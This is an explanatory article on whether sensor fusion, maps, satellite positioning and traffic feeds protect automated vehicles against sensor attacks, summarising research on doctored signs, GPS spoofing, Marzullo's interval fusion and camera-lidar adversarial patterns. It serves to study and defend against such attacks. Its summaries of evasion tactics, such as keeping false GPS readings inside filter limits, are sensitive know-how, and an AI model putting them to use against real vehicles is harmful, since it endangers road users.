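# Sensor fusion, maps, satellite positioning and traffic data as defences against attacks on the sensors of automated vehicles

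## How an automated vehicle senses, locates itself and uses outside data

An automated vehicle uses software to do some or all of the driving. The engineering association SAE International grades these vehicles from level 0, where a person does everything, to level 5, where a person never needs to take over. At level 2, software steers and controls the speed while a human driver watches the road and stays responsible. At level 4, software drives unsupervised, but only within limits the operator sets, such as certain districts of a city.

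At either level, the software uses sensor readings to work out what surrounds the vehicle and where the vehicle is, so a person who can corrupt those readings gains some influence over how it drives. Researchers have done this with stickers on road signs, projected light and false radio signals. A common defence is to check each sensor against other sensors, a stored map, satellite positioning and traffic data. How well this can work depends on what each source measures.

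Suppose a vehicle approaches a junction at 50 km/h. A sign on the right lowers the limit to 30 km/h, and a traffic light stands a little further on. The software needs the number on the sign, the colour of the light, the distance to anything in the way, and the vehicle's position to within a lane.

### What the sensors on board measure

A camera records light as an image of coloured pixels. Only the camera can capture colour and printed text. Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, rate the colour resolution of cameras as high and that of lidar and radar as none. A single image does not measure distance directly, so software has to infer it. Darkness, glare and fog all degrade the image.

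Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return or, in some designs, measures a shift in the light's frequency, as *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes. A pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, so the reflecting surface is 30 metres away. Millions of such measurements make a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture of surfaces. The speed-limit sign appears in it as a flat plate on a pole, very accurately positioned but without its number. Lidar works at night because it emits its own light, though Wei and colleagues rate it only medium in rain and poor in fog.

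Radar does the same job with radio waves, usually at around 77 gigahertz, and also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding. Rain, fog and darkness hardly affect it. Its picture is coarse, however, and depends on what objects are made of. *AD$^2$* (2026), a paper on attacks against camera-based driving software, notes that metal returns a strong signal while wood is almost transparent to radar.

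The inertial sensor measures only the vehicle's own motion. Its accelerometers and gyroscopes register acceleration and rotation, which software adds up to track movement from a known starting point. The estimated position drifts as errors accumulate. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (2026), a survey of positioning methods, notes that software must integrate inertial readings twice to obtain a position. A constant error *b* in the measured acceleration therefore grows into a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared becomes half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute. An odometer, which counts wheel turns, drifts more slowly because it needs only one integration.

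A GPS receiver gives an absolute position and an accurate time, but no information about the surroundings. According to *Vehicular Wireless Positioning*, commercial receivers are accurate to less than a metre, and correction techniques improve this to decimetres or centimetres. These figures apply when reception is good, but tunnels block the signals and tall buildings reflect them.

Sensors with such different weaknesses can correct some of one another's errors. Waymo (2021), the robotaxi company in the Alphabet group, gives the example of a camera that detects a stop sign in a shopping street, where lidar can help establish whether the sign is real or a reflection in a shop window. Lidar can show whether there is a solid plate at that spot, but not what is printed on it. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) conclude in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* that lidar cannot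 make up for errors because software can recognize signs only from camera images. A sign with altered digits is still a solid plate of the right size in the right place, so its lidar readings will match those of the unaltered sign.

### Data from outside the vehicle

If no other sensor on board can check the number, the check has to come from an off-board source, meaning one whose information originates outside the vehicle. There are four main ones:

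- An HD map, a high-definition stored map that gives lanes, signs and traffic lights to within centimetres.
- Satellite positioning, called GPS here for short.
- Traffic feeds, in which a service reports speeds, jams and closures, largely from the movements of phones and other cars.
- V2X, short radio messages between a vehicle and other vehicles or roadside equipment.

GPS counts as outside data even though the receiver is on board. A lidar or radar unit emits its own pulse and measures the echo, whereas a GPS receiver emits nothing and relies on satellites that each broadcast the time and their own orbit. The receiver records when each broadcast arrives and uses the delays from at least four satellites to compute its position and the error of its own clock. Everything else in that calculation comes from the broadcasts, so a working receiver that accepts a false one will compute a false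 position. Waymo also describes GPS as external data, which can lose signal strength.

The HD map counts as off-board for a similar reason. The vehicle may store the file, but its contents come from earlier survey drives and updates.

At the junction, the sources can contribute the following.

| Source | Number on the sign | Colour of the light | Vehicle's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Yes | Yes | By matching landmarks to the map |
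| Lidar | No, only the plate | No, only the housing | By matching landmarks to the map |
| Radar | No | No | By matching, more coarsely |
| Inertial sensor | No | No | Movement since the last known position |
| HD map | The limit as last surveyed | No, only where the light stands | Supplies the landmarks |
| GPS | No | No | Yes |
| Traffic feed | Not normally | No | No |
| V2X | If roadside equipment sends it | If roadside equipment sends it | Not normally |

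An automated vehicle has half a dozen sources of information about its position, but fewer for speed limits and traffic lights. It can get the speed limit from its camera or its map, but the map will not show a temporary limit that roadworkers put up that morning. Only the camera can tell it the colour of a traffic light, unless the junction has a transmitter that broadcasts it.

### Where the software combines its sources

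Sensor fusion means combining readings from several sources into one estimate of the vehicle's position or surroundings. Much of it happens inside the neural networks that detect objects, and there the order of the steps matters. Wei and colleagues set this out formally. Let *D*₁ to *D*ₙ be the raw data from *n* sensors, *E* a step that extracts features (edges, shapes, surfaces), *H* a step that turns features into a result such as "car, 20 metres ahead", and *G* the step that merges. The final output *Z* is then one of these:

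- Early fusion: *Z* = *H*(*E*(*G*(*D*₁, …, *D*ₙ)))
- Intermediate fusion: *Z* = *H*(*G*(*E*(*D*₁), …, *E*(*D*ₙ)))
- Late fusion: *Z* = *G*(*H*(*E*(*D*₁)), …, *H*(*E*(*D*ₙ)))

The merging step *G* comes later in each successive line. With early fusion, the software might project radar points onto the camera image before any network analyses either. With intermediate fusion, which Wei and colleagues describe as the most widely used, the network extracts features from each sensor's data separately, then overlays them, often on a shared overhead grid of the road. With late fusion, the software produces a complete result from each sensor's data, then reconciles the results.

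The stage at which a vehicle fuses its sensor data matters considerably for security. Gupta and Passerone (2026) observe in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* that early and intermediate fusion merge the data before anything has checked the sensors separately, so a disturbance in one stream can spread into the shared representation. Late fusion keeps separate camera and lidar results that software can compare. However, the network may miss some of what it could have learned from the two streams together, such as a faint pedestrian who is uncertain in each but clear when they are combined.

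The vehicle also combines sensor data to work out where it is on the map, which is called localization. GPS gives an absolute position that may jump about, while the inertial sensor tracks movement smoothly but drifts. An algorithm, commonly a Kalman filter, combines the two, weighting each by its expected error. Robotaxis add map matching. Their software compares kerbs, poles and lane markings in the live sensor data with those on the HD map to find the position where they line up. Waymo uses this method instead of relying on GPS alone, and fits its vehicles with two inertial systems that cross-check each other. However, map matching usually needs a rough starting position, which often comes from GPS.

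The map can also serve as a prior, the statistical term for what one assumes before looking at new evidence. At the junction, the map gives the location of the traffic light and localization gives that of the vehicle, so the software can calculate where the light should appear in the camera image and search there. This saves computing time and keeps the software from mistaking a van's brake lights for a red signal. It also makes the camera's result depend on the estimate of the vehicle's position and heading. An error of one degree in heading shifts the expected position of a light 50 metres away by almost a metre.

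The same map can serve as a prior and as a check, but these are different uses. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls HD maps a "prior" and, a few lines later, another input like the sensors. When the map is a separate input, it can conflict with the live data, and Waymo (2020) described how its system compares the two to detect that a road has changed. A map used as a prior has already influenced what the camera software searched for, so agreement between the map and the camera proves less.

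### Camera-led cars and robotaxis in late 2026

The comparisons a vehicle can make depend on what its maker installed. In ordinary cars, sign reading is a driver-assistance function that uses a camera behind the windscreen. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found direct evidence of such cameras at 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. Tesla has built its whole driving system around cameras. Gupta and Passerone count 8 to 11 exterior cameras on its cars and no lidar. Accounts of radar differ. Their table lists a radar unit but calls the perception vision-only, whereas Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, write that Tesla deliberately leaves out both radar and lidar.

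Most robotaxis carry far more sensors. Gupta and Passerone list 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars for Waymo's sixth-generation system, and 12 cameras, eight lidars and six radars for the RT6 of the Chinese company Baidu. Both companies also use HD maps. Waymo argues that its 200 million driverless miles have shown that cameras alone are not enough, but the post making this argument does not compare its fleet with a camera-only one. Research also tends to involve vehicles with several kinds of sensor. In the survey of practitioners and academics in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), 95% reported lidar in the systems they worked with and 93% reported cameras, while about half reported radar and about half reported GPS with inertial sensing.

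For years, camera-led cars had a human supervisor and driverless cars had lidar, but this division no longer holds. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater without steering wheel or pedals, began public rides in Austin in September 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that rides began in Dallas on 19 November. On 17 November, the Texas register of driverless vehicles held 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), though registered vehicles are not necessarily carrying passengers.

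Waymo still has about a hundred times as much experience as Tesla, which put its own unsupervised total at nearly 2 million miles at the end of September. Waymo is also expanding across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Privately owned Teslas still require human supervision. Tesla does not expect to lift that requirement before the second quarter of 2027, and then only inside its robotaxi zones, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*.

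### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial input is something placed in the world or in a signal to make a perception system misinterpret it. Spoofing is narrower. It means sending a sensor or receiver a false signal that it processes as genuine, as with the false satellite broadcast above. Wang and colleagues classify attacks by their aim. Hiding attacks prevent software from detecting a real sign, while appearing attacks make it detect a sign that is not there. The same terms apply to cars and pedestrians.

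In the best-known case of a doctored sign, from 2017, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers, arranged to resemble graffiti, on a stop sign, and a neural network classified it as a speed-limit sign reading 45. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, the network had three convolutional layers and one further layer. It was trained to name signs in images that already showed one, so it did not have to find the sign in a street scene, and it was not connected to a car.

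An attack can succeed at the model level, where the network's output is wrong, or at the vehicle level, where the vehicle's behaviour changes. For example, the vehicle may run a stop sign, brake for nothing or leave its lane. An attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect, means little unless readers know which kind of success the experimenters counted.

Suppose the software examines ten camera frames as the car approaches a sign and stores the sign as soon as it detects it in any one of them. A hiding attack must then work in all ten frames, so one that works in 90% of single frames succeeds on the whole approach with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35%. An appearing attack needs to work in only one frame, so one that works in 10% of single frames succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65%. These figures treat the frames as independent, which successive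 frames are not, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Wang and colleagues found that cars on sale commonly store signs in this way, and 28 of their 30 combinations of published hiding attack, sign and car had no effect on the car's sign reading.

Later checks may stop a wrong detection from causing a wrong manoeuvre. Waymo, for example, runs a separate system that tests every planned path against physical limits and traffic law. But later stages can also make an error worse. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues warn that planning and control software treats the output of perception as correct, with little or no human oversight, and that fusion itself can amplify an error.

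## The argument that more sources make a vehicle harder to deceive

A doctored speed-limit sign corrupts what the camera records and leaves every other source untouched. That makes it a single-sensor attack, and the usual case for extra sensors, maps and traffic data is that they defeat attacks of this kind. The case sounds like common sense, but it needs five premises:

1. One corrupted source cannot decide the fused result.
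2. An attacker can reach only one source.
3. The sources report on the same fact.
4. The added source is itself sound.
5. The vehicle can act safely when its sources disagree.

If all five premises are true, a person who corrupts one source cannot make the vehicle drive dangerously. However, each premise can be false independently of the others, and the consequences depend on which one is false.

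Premise 1 is about the fusion software. If one wrong source can determine the result, every added source gives an attacker another way to deceive the vehicle, and a vehicle with five sensors may be easier to deceive than a vehicle with one. Premise 2 is about which sources an attacker can tamper with. An attacker who can tamper with two sources out of three, or with a part that two of them share, controls the majority, and the one good source will look like the faulty one.

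Premise 3 fails for the doctored sign, because lidar cannot read the number. If the software still trusts the camera more when the two sensors match, the check makes it more likely to accept the false number.

Premise 4 matters most for off-board data. If the camera correctly reads a temporary speed limit at roadworks but the stored map lacks it, a vehicle whose software gives the map priority will drive too fast there, even without an attacker. An attacker who can alter the map can cause the same error.

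If premise 5 is false, the attacker only has to make two sources disagree, without deceiving the vehicle about anything in particular. The vehicle may then brake in a fast lane or refuse to move. This is a denial-of-service attack, which makes the vehicle stop, slow down or refuse to drive when it need not.

### Why it takes a third source to settle a conflict

Suppose the camera reads a speed limit sign as 80 and the map lists the limit as 30. The software can tell that at least one of them is wrong, which it could not do with the camera alone, but it cannot tell which. It can follow a rule, such as preferring the camera because signs change, or the lower limit because it is safer. An attacker who learns the rule will corrupt whichever source it favours. A third source, such as a roadside transmitter that broadcasts 30, breaks the tie, and the majority is right as long as no more than one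 of the three is wrong.

*The Safety Shell* (2023), a paper on architectures for automated driving, notes that majority voting among three systems is common in aviation. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022) describes a version for cars, in which three microcontrollers process data from camera, radar and lidar and a fourth checks whether at least two of the three agree.

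BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a level 3 system that drives itself in limited conditions but can ask the driver to take over, uses a related rule. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), one channel combines data from all the sensors, while individual sensor channels each supply their own safety constraint. If the vehicle's current state violates two or more of these constraints, the system switches to a safe fallback path. With three such channels, a single corrupted one cannot trigger the fallback alone, or block it when the other two constraints are violated. The paper explains that majority voting reduces both missed objects and phantom ones, which could cause an unnecessary emergency stop.

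Voting works well for yes-or-no questions. Mobileye, an Israeli company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, points out that with more options there may be no majority, as when three systems propose turning left, turning right and going straight. Mobileye instead gives each system a different job. A primary system proposes an action, a guardian system judges whether the proposal is valid, and a fallback system supplies a replacement if it is not. At least two of the three have to fail for a wrong action to get through. Mobileye states as a theorem that if each system fails with probability at most *ε*, and the failures are independent, the combination fails with a probability of the order of *ε*².

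### Marzullo's intervals

Positions raise a different problem, because two good measurements of the same position are never exactly equal. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) therefore treats each reading as an interval that should contain the true value. If at most *f* of *n* intervals are wrong, at least *n* − *f* are correct, and the true value must lie inside all of the correct ones. Marzullo's algorithm finds the smallest and largest points that lie in at least *n* − *f* intervals and returns the range between them. It also flags any sensor whose interval does not touch that range, since that sensor must be wrong.

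In this example, a vehicle's true sideways position is 0 metres. With three sources and at most one of them wrong, the algorithm finds the points that lie in at least two intervals.

| | False GPS signal | Wrong map |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | [1.5, 2.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| Lidar, matched to the map | [−0.1, 0.1] | [1.9, 2.1] |
| Camera, matched to the map | [−0.3, 0.2] | [1.7, 2.2] |
| Result | [−0.1, 0.1] | [1.9, 2.1] |
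| Source flagged as wrong | GPS | GPS |

In the first case, lidar and camera outvote the false GPS reading, and the result is correct to within 10 centimetres. A plain average of the three midpoints is 0.65 metres off. Weighting each midpoint by its precision (one over the square of half the interval's width) cuts the error to 6 centimetres, but only because the false GPS interval is wide. If that interval had a half-width of 5 centimetres, the weighted average would be 1.55 metres off. Whether premise 1 holds therefore depends on both the number of sources and the rule that combines them.

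In the second case, lidar and camera both find the vehicle's position by matching landmarks to the same HD map, which is wrong by two metres, so both give a position near 2. The algorithm returns a range around 2 and flags the GPS receiver, the only correct source. The wrong map is a common cause, meaning one event or shared part that makes several sources wrong together. The example has three sensors, but only two things can fail separately, the map and the GPS signal. Marzullo's method calls for sensors that fail independently, and he concedes that such a set may be difficult to construct.

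Even without a common cause, the algorithm may miss a false reading that stays close to the others. Suppose the lidar and camera are correct again, and the false GPS interval is [0.15, 1.15]. It overlaps the camera's interval slightly but not the lidar's. The points in at least two intervals run from −0.1 to 0.1 and from 0.15 to 0.2, so the algorithm returns [−0.1, 0.2]. All three sensors' intervals overlap that range, so the algorithm flags none of them, although lidar and GPS cannot both be right. The attacker has gained little, since the range still contains 0 and has grown by only 10 centimetres. Marzullo gives a similar case, in which one of two sensors must be wrong but there is no way to tell which.

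Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used proof-checking software to confirm that the range always contains the true value, given the assumptions. But he preferred a later variant by Schmid and Schossmaier, in which small changes in the readings produce only small changes in the result. Marzullo's result can jump. If the false GPS interval above starts at 0.20, it just touches the camera's interval and the result extends to 0.2, but if it starts at 0.21, the result ends at 0.1. A one-centimetre change in a reading therefore moves the edge of the estimate by ten centimetres, which can cause difficulty for software that uses the estimate to steer.

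The number of sensors required depends on how they fail. If a failed sensor always shows that it has failed, for instance by going blank, the software can ignore it, and one working sensor is enough. If a failed sensor can return any value, but the software can recognise an interval that is too wide, the method needs at least 2*f* + 1 sensors to tolerate *f* failures, or three sensors for one failure. If the software cannot recognise an interval that is too wide, the method needs 3*f* + 1, or four sensors for one failure. Ordinary breakdowns are often visible, but an attacker will prefer a reading that looks normal, so a vehicle needs more sources to withstand one attack than one breakdown.

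### How many corrupted sensors an estimate can survive

Marzullo's algorithm compares readings taken at about the same moment. A vehicle also has a history, and false readings may fail to fit the way a real car moves. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how much this helps. Their model is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *Ax*ₜ  and  *y*ₜ = *Cx*ₜ + *e*ₜ

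where *x*ₜ is the state of the system at time *t* (for a car, its position and speed), the matrix *A* describes how the state changes from one step to the next, *y*ₜ contains the readings of *p* sensors, and *C* describes what each sensor measures. The vector *e*ₜ is the attack. It is zero for every sensor the attacker does not control and can be anything at all for the others.

They prove that software can recover the true state despite *q* corrupted sensors if and only if any two different states would produce different readings, at some point in the series, in more than 2*q* sensors. Suppose that only two sensors can distinguish "in the lane" from "two metres to the left", and that the attacker controls one of them. The car is in the lane, and the other sensor reads correctly, but the attacker makes the controlled sensor read two metres to the left. The software would receive exactly the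 same readings if the car really were two metres to the left and the attacker controlled the other sensor, so no algorithm can tell the two situations apart.

An estimate can therefore be protected only if fewer than half of the *p* sensors are corrupted. For almost all systems of this form, the limit is ⌈*p*/2 − 1⌉ corrupted sensors, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is none out of two, one out of three or four, and two out of five. Using past readings does not remove the need for a majority of uncorrupted sensors, though it can let a sensor contribute information about things it does not measure directly.

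"Almost all" has a technical meaning here. It excludes special cases in which parts of the system are unconnected, and such cases are common in vehicles. At a junction without a transmitter, only the camera registers the colour of a traffic light, so the vehicle cannot tolerate a corrupted camera for that task, however many other sensors it carries. The same problem affects position, though less obviously. An inertial sensor measures acceleration, which a constant sideways offset of two metres does not change. In a vehicle with GPS, lidar and an inertial sensor, therefore, only two of the three sensors can determine where it is. The inertial sensor can still expose a sudden jump in the GPS position, but not a shift slower than its own drift.

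The proof also assumes that the software knows *A* and *C* exactly, that the readings contain no noise, and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Real sensors are noisy, so an attacker can hide small errors among the ordinary ones. Fawzi and colleagues argue that a fixed set of attacked sensors is realistic when taking over a sensor is slow compared with the estimation. That seems reasonable for someone breaking into a control network, but less so for someone with a projector who can switch targets within seconds. Finding the smallest set of attacked sensors that would explain the readings also generally becomes impractically slow as the number of sensors grows, so the researchers propose a faster method that may correct fewer attacks.

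Their assumptions are more pessimistic than Marzullo's in one respect. He assumes that sensors fail independently, whereas they assume nothing about the size or pattern of the false readings, because an attacker's readings need not resemble random noise.

### What a second source does to the odds

Engineers often argue for redundancy by multiplying probabilities. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) does this for a vehicle with two independent sensing systems, both of which would have to fail at the same moment. It takes the human probability of a crash as about 2 × 10⁻⁵ and assumes that each system is only as good as a human, so the probability that both fail together is the square of that figure, 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

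Suppose an attacker tries to fool two sources and succeeds with each 10% of the time.

| What the attack needs | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources fail, independently | 0.1 × 0.1 | 1% |
| Either source fails | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 | 19% |
| Both fail, and a common cause defeats both 5% of the time | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 | about 6% |

The 1% and the 19% can apply to the same vehicle. If it brakes whenever either source reports an obstacle, an attacker who wants to hide a real obstacle has to fool both sources and succeeds 1% of the time. An attacker who wants to make it brake for nothing has to fool only one, and succeeds 19% of the time, nearly twice as often as against a single source. If the vehicle brakes only when both sources agree, hiding an obstacle succeeds 19% of the time and causing false braking 1%. With a two-out-of-three majority, both attacks succeed 2.8% of the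 time, provided the third source is as hard to fool and as independent as the other two.

Better sensors hardly help when a common cause can make both sources fail. If engineers improved both sources so that each failed separately only 1% of the time, the attack would still succeed 5.01% of the time, almost always because of something the sources share.

People who multiply the subsystems' failure probabilities know that this requires independence. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a Mobileye paper, uses a weaker condition. It assumes that two subsystems fail together with probability at most *cp*², where *p* is the failure probability of each and *c* is a constant that equals 1 if they are completely independent. A majority of three subsystems is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, and there are three possible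 pairs, so the majority fails with probability at most 3*cp*². This is a strong guarantee if *c* is small, but the formula does not determine the size of *c*.

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained neural networks on standard sets of small images and recorded whether different networks made mistakes on the same images. Giving the networks separate training data, different architectures and different starting values did not make their errors independent. Even the most diverse networks had an error correlation close to 0.60, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always fail together. Further training could reduce the correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. Feeding the networks different views of three-dimensional digits,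 as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, though still not enough to match independent systems.

If two sources each fail with probability *p* and their failures have correlation *ρ*, they fail together with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), which for small *p* is roughly *ρp*. With *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.6 this is 6.4%, close to the common-cause example. Correlation raises the probability of joint failure by a larger factor when *p* is smaller. If *p* is one in 10,000, independent sources would fail together once in 100 million cases, and sources with a correlation of 0.6 would do so about 6,000 times as often, which is the value *c* would take in the Mobileye paper.

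The networks in this 2021 experiment classified letters, digits and small photographs. Camera and lidar data differ more than two views of a digit do, so the 0.60 is not a reliable estimate for a robotaxi. The errors were also accidental, so the experiment does not measure what a deliberate attacker could do. It still shifts the burden of proof to developers, who have to demonstrate independence.

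Mobileye claims on its product page, *True Redundancy*, that validating two separate channels takes tens of thousands of hours of driving data for each, while a fused system would need hundreds of millions. The saving comes from multiplying the two channels' failure rates (ten thousand is the square root of a hundred million), and it shrinks if the channels tend to fail together.

Some designs are meant to provide independence through software. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes two perception paths, one with several AI models and the other with simpler, non-AI algorithms. Different algorithms are less likely to share a bug or a gap in their training data. But if a sensor accepts a false signal, that signal reaches every algorithm that reads the sensor.

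### Redundancy, cameras alone and the security objection

Waymo and Mobileye both combine cameras, radar and lidar, but they describe the purpose in opposite terms. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) objects to the common practice of merging all sensors into one model of the surroundings, because the car then needs every sensor and has no spare. Mobileye puts cameras in one channel and radar with lidar in another, and each channel builds a complete model. The company ran separate fleets of development cars to show that each channel could drive alone. Its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compared this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking, "What is the probability that they both crash simultaneously?" In a later announcement, Mobileye said the two subsystems "serve as backups to each other".

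In August 2026, Waymo's chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said that different kinds of sensor are "not backups to each other", as quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*. He argued that their combined view is far better than that of any one sensor, and that weak sensing leads to "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". He added, however, that having several kinds of sensor protects against physical failures, such as a leaf over a camera.

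Mobileye's description is more relevant to resisting an attacker. Its separate channels are a form of late fusion, so the software can compare two complete results. But two channels can only reveal a conflict, not show which result is wrong. An undated fact sheet from Mobileye proposes cameras and radar all round the car and a single lidar facing forward, so a majority among three kinds of sensor is possible only ahead. Both executives were also talking about accidents, such as a leaf or two phones crashing at once, whereas an attacker could choose the moment and try to make both channels fail together.

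Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, rejects the extra sensors. In August 2025, Uber's chief executive said that all of Uber's partners used cameras, radar and lidar, and that he thought this was right but could be proven wrong. Teslarati reported Musk's reply on X: "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention." If they disagree with the cameras, he asked, "which one wins?" He said that this ambiguity increased risk and that Tesla had turned off its cars' radars to improve safety. He gave no figures in the post. He also claimed that sensor disagreement was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways. Futurism called this untrue, since Waymo had been testing on highways since 2024 with an employee behind the wheel. Electrek (2025) reported that Tesla engineers had tried to persuade Musk to keep radar and that he overruled them.

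Musk's question is fair, and it amounts to a denial of premise 5. *The Safety Shell* identifies the same problem in architectures that compare different kinds of perception system. These systems constantly disagree in ways that do not matter, and each disagreement can trigger the fallback and stop the vehicle. Suppose two systems are both working properly at ten frames a second and disagree noticeably in one frame out of 10,000. A vehicle that stopped at every such disagreement would stop about every 17 minutes. Developers therefore need rules for deciding which disagreements matter and how to respond, and those rules can be wrong.

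The argument is much weaker when applied to attacks. Removing lidar removes the disagreement but not the camera's error. If someone projects an image of a pedestrian onto the road, a car with only cameras has no conflicting data and brakes for the image. Leaving out a sensor does give attackers one less sensor to target, which helps wherever premise 1 fails and any single source can mislead the vehicle. Musk did not make that argument, and it would need evidence about how a particular system fuses its data.

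Security researchers accept that fusion helps but dispute the reason people give for relying on it. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) examined localization that combines GPS, lidar and inertial readings. Many experts believed this combination could defeat false GPS signals in practice, because GPS alone cannot determine the result. Shen and colleagues replied that the algorithms are "mainly designed for improving accuracy and robustness, instead of security". A typical filter discards readings that are too far from its current estimate. This works against occasional glitches, which are random and usually large, but an attacker can keep each false reading close enough to pass. In their tests, fusion reduced the effect of most false signals, but GPS could take over the estimate when the algorithm's confidence was low, and an attacker can wait for such a period.

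In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) challenged the "popular belief" that additional sensors automatically reduce the risk of attack. They misled an object-detection network that merges camera and lidar data by changing only the camera image. They tested only one open-source model, to which they had full access. One defence they left for others to try was having the sensors validate one another before their data reach the network.

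## When one corrupted sensor changes the fused result

Marzullo's algorithm prevents one corrupted sensor from deciding the fused result because it has an explicit rule for ignoring readings that too few other sensors support. Neural networks that merge camera data with lidar or radar data have no such rule unless their designers add one. They learn how much weight to give each sensor from training data, which ordinarily contain no attacks.

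### How a network comes to lean on one sensor

In intermediate fusion, each sensor's features are lists of numbers. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes two main ways to combine them. Some networks project both sensors' features onto the same points or the same overhead grid and join them, so that each grid cell holds camera numbers followed by lidar numbers. Others use cross-attention, which calculates how much each possible object should draw on each part of the data. Either way, later layers multiply the numbers by weights and add up the results.

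Reduced to one feature per sensor, the score for a possible car is

*s* = *w*꜀*x*꜀ + *w*ₗ*x*ₗ

where *x*꜀ and *x*ₗ are the camera and lidar features and *w*꜀ and *w*ₗ are their weights. Suppose the weights are 0.3 for the camera and 0.7 for lidar, and the network reports a car if *s* exceeds 0.5. A real car gives 0.9 on both features, so *s* is 0.9. If mud covers the camera and its feature drops to 0, *s* is 0.63 and the network still reports the car. But if an attacker can push the camera feature to −1, *s* falls to 0.33 and the car disappears. The low weight protects the network from losing the camera, but not from an extreme value. A real network has millions of weights and many non-linear steps, some of which do limit extreme values, but ordinary training does not ensure that they limit them enough.

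Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce errors on recorded drives. In those recordings, the camera and lidar nearly always show the same car in the same place, so there are few examples of one sensor contradicting the other. The resulting weights reflect how informative each sensor is, which has little to do with how hard that sensor is to tamper with.

Park and colleagues measured how much AVOD, the camera-lidar model they attacked, relies on lidar. They took 600 road scenes and paired the images from each with the lidar data from the others, making 360,000 combinations. AVOD still found 91% of the objects in the lidar data, even though the images showed different scenes.

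Networks that combine a camera with radar tend to rely more on the camera. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, attribute this to the density of the data, since an image covers the whole scene while radar returns only scattered points. Many designs also find possible objects in the image first and then keep only the radar points that match one. This is a limited consistency check, because the radar data cannot be used to reject what the camera detects.

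### Attacks through the camera

AVOD's reliance on lidar did not protect it from altered images. Park and colleagues changed only the camera pixels in KITTI, a public collection of matched camera and lidar recordings, and made the model miss 94% of 10,920 vehicles and 97% of 7,585 pedestrians and cyclists. Attacks that made it detect nonexistent vehicles worked in 89% of attempts, even though the researchers had first removed every candidate position without lidar points. These attacks required more than four times as much image distortion as the hiding attacks, which fits a model that gets most of its evidence from lidar. A single pattern designed to work on any vehicle hid 64% of them, while patches of random noise hid none.

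Park and colleagues call the image the model's "Achilles' heel". The model relies mainly on lidar to detect objects, but the image can still override the lidar, as in the example with the weights. However, they edited stored images and had no camera-only model for comparison, so their figures show that fusion failed but not whether it did better than a camera alone.

Cheng and colleagues did make that comparison, testing six camera-lidar models and one camera-only model, BEVFormer, on nuScenes, another public set of driving recordings. When they added an adversarial pattern to the image of a car ahead, the fused models' average detection score for that car fell 79%, from 0.728 to 0.156, while BEVFormer's fell 90%, from 0.955 to 0.095. Fusion reduced the damage, but each of the six fused models still averaged below 0.3, the score above which the researchers counted a detection as valid. They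 tested only one target car, using the first half of the recording to design the pattern and the second half to test it.

A pattern on the road surface gave a very different result. It was meant to hide any nearby object, including ones that weren't there when the researchers designed it. Four of the fused models and BEVFormer performed almost as well as before. The other two models were measured by the same score, mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. Their scores dropped from 0.824 to 0.353 and from 0.886 to 0.553.

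Cheng and colleagues found that the two vulnerable fusion models were probably easier to attack than a camera-only model because of how they process images, not because they use fusion. Both use a Swin Transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to one another, whereas BEVFormer and most of the others use ResNet, whose filters each cover a few neighbouring pixels. When the researchers retrained one of the vulnerable models with ResNet, the areas of the image in which it was sensitive to attack shrank towards the objects themselves. ResNet is therefore a sensible choice, but the ResNet models also failed to detect the car that carried the attack pattern.

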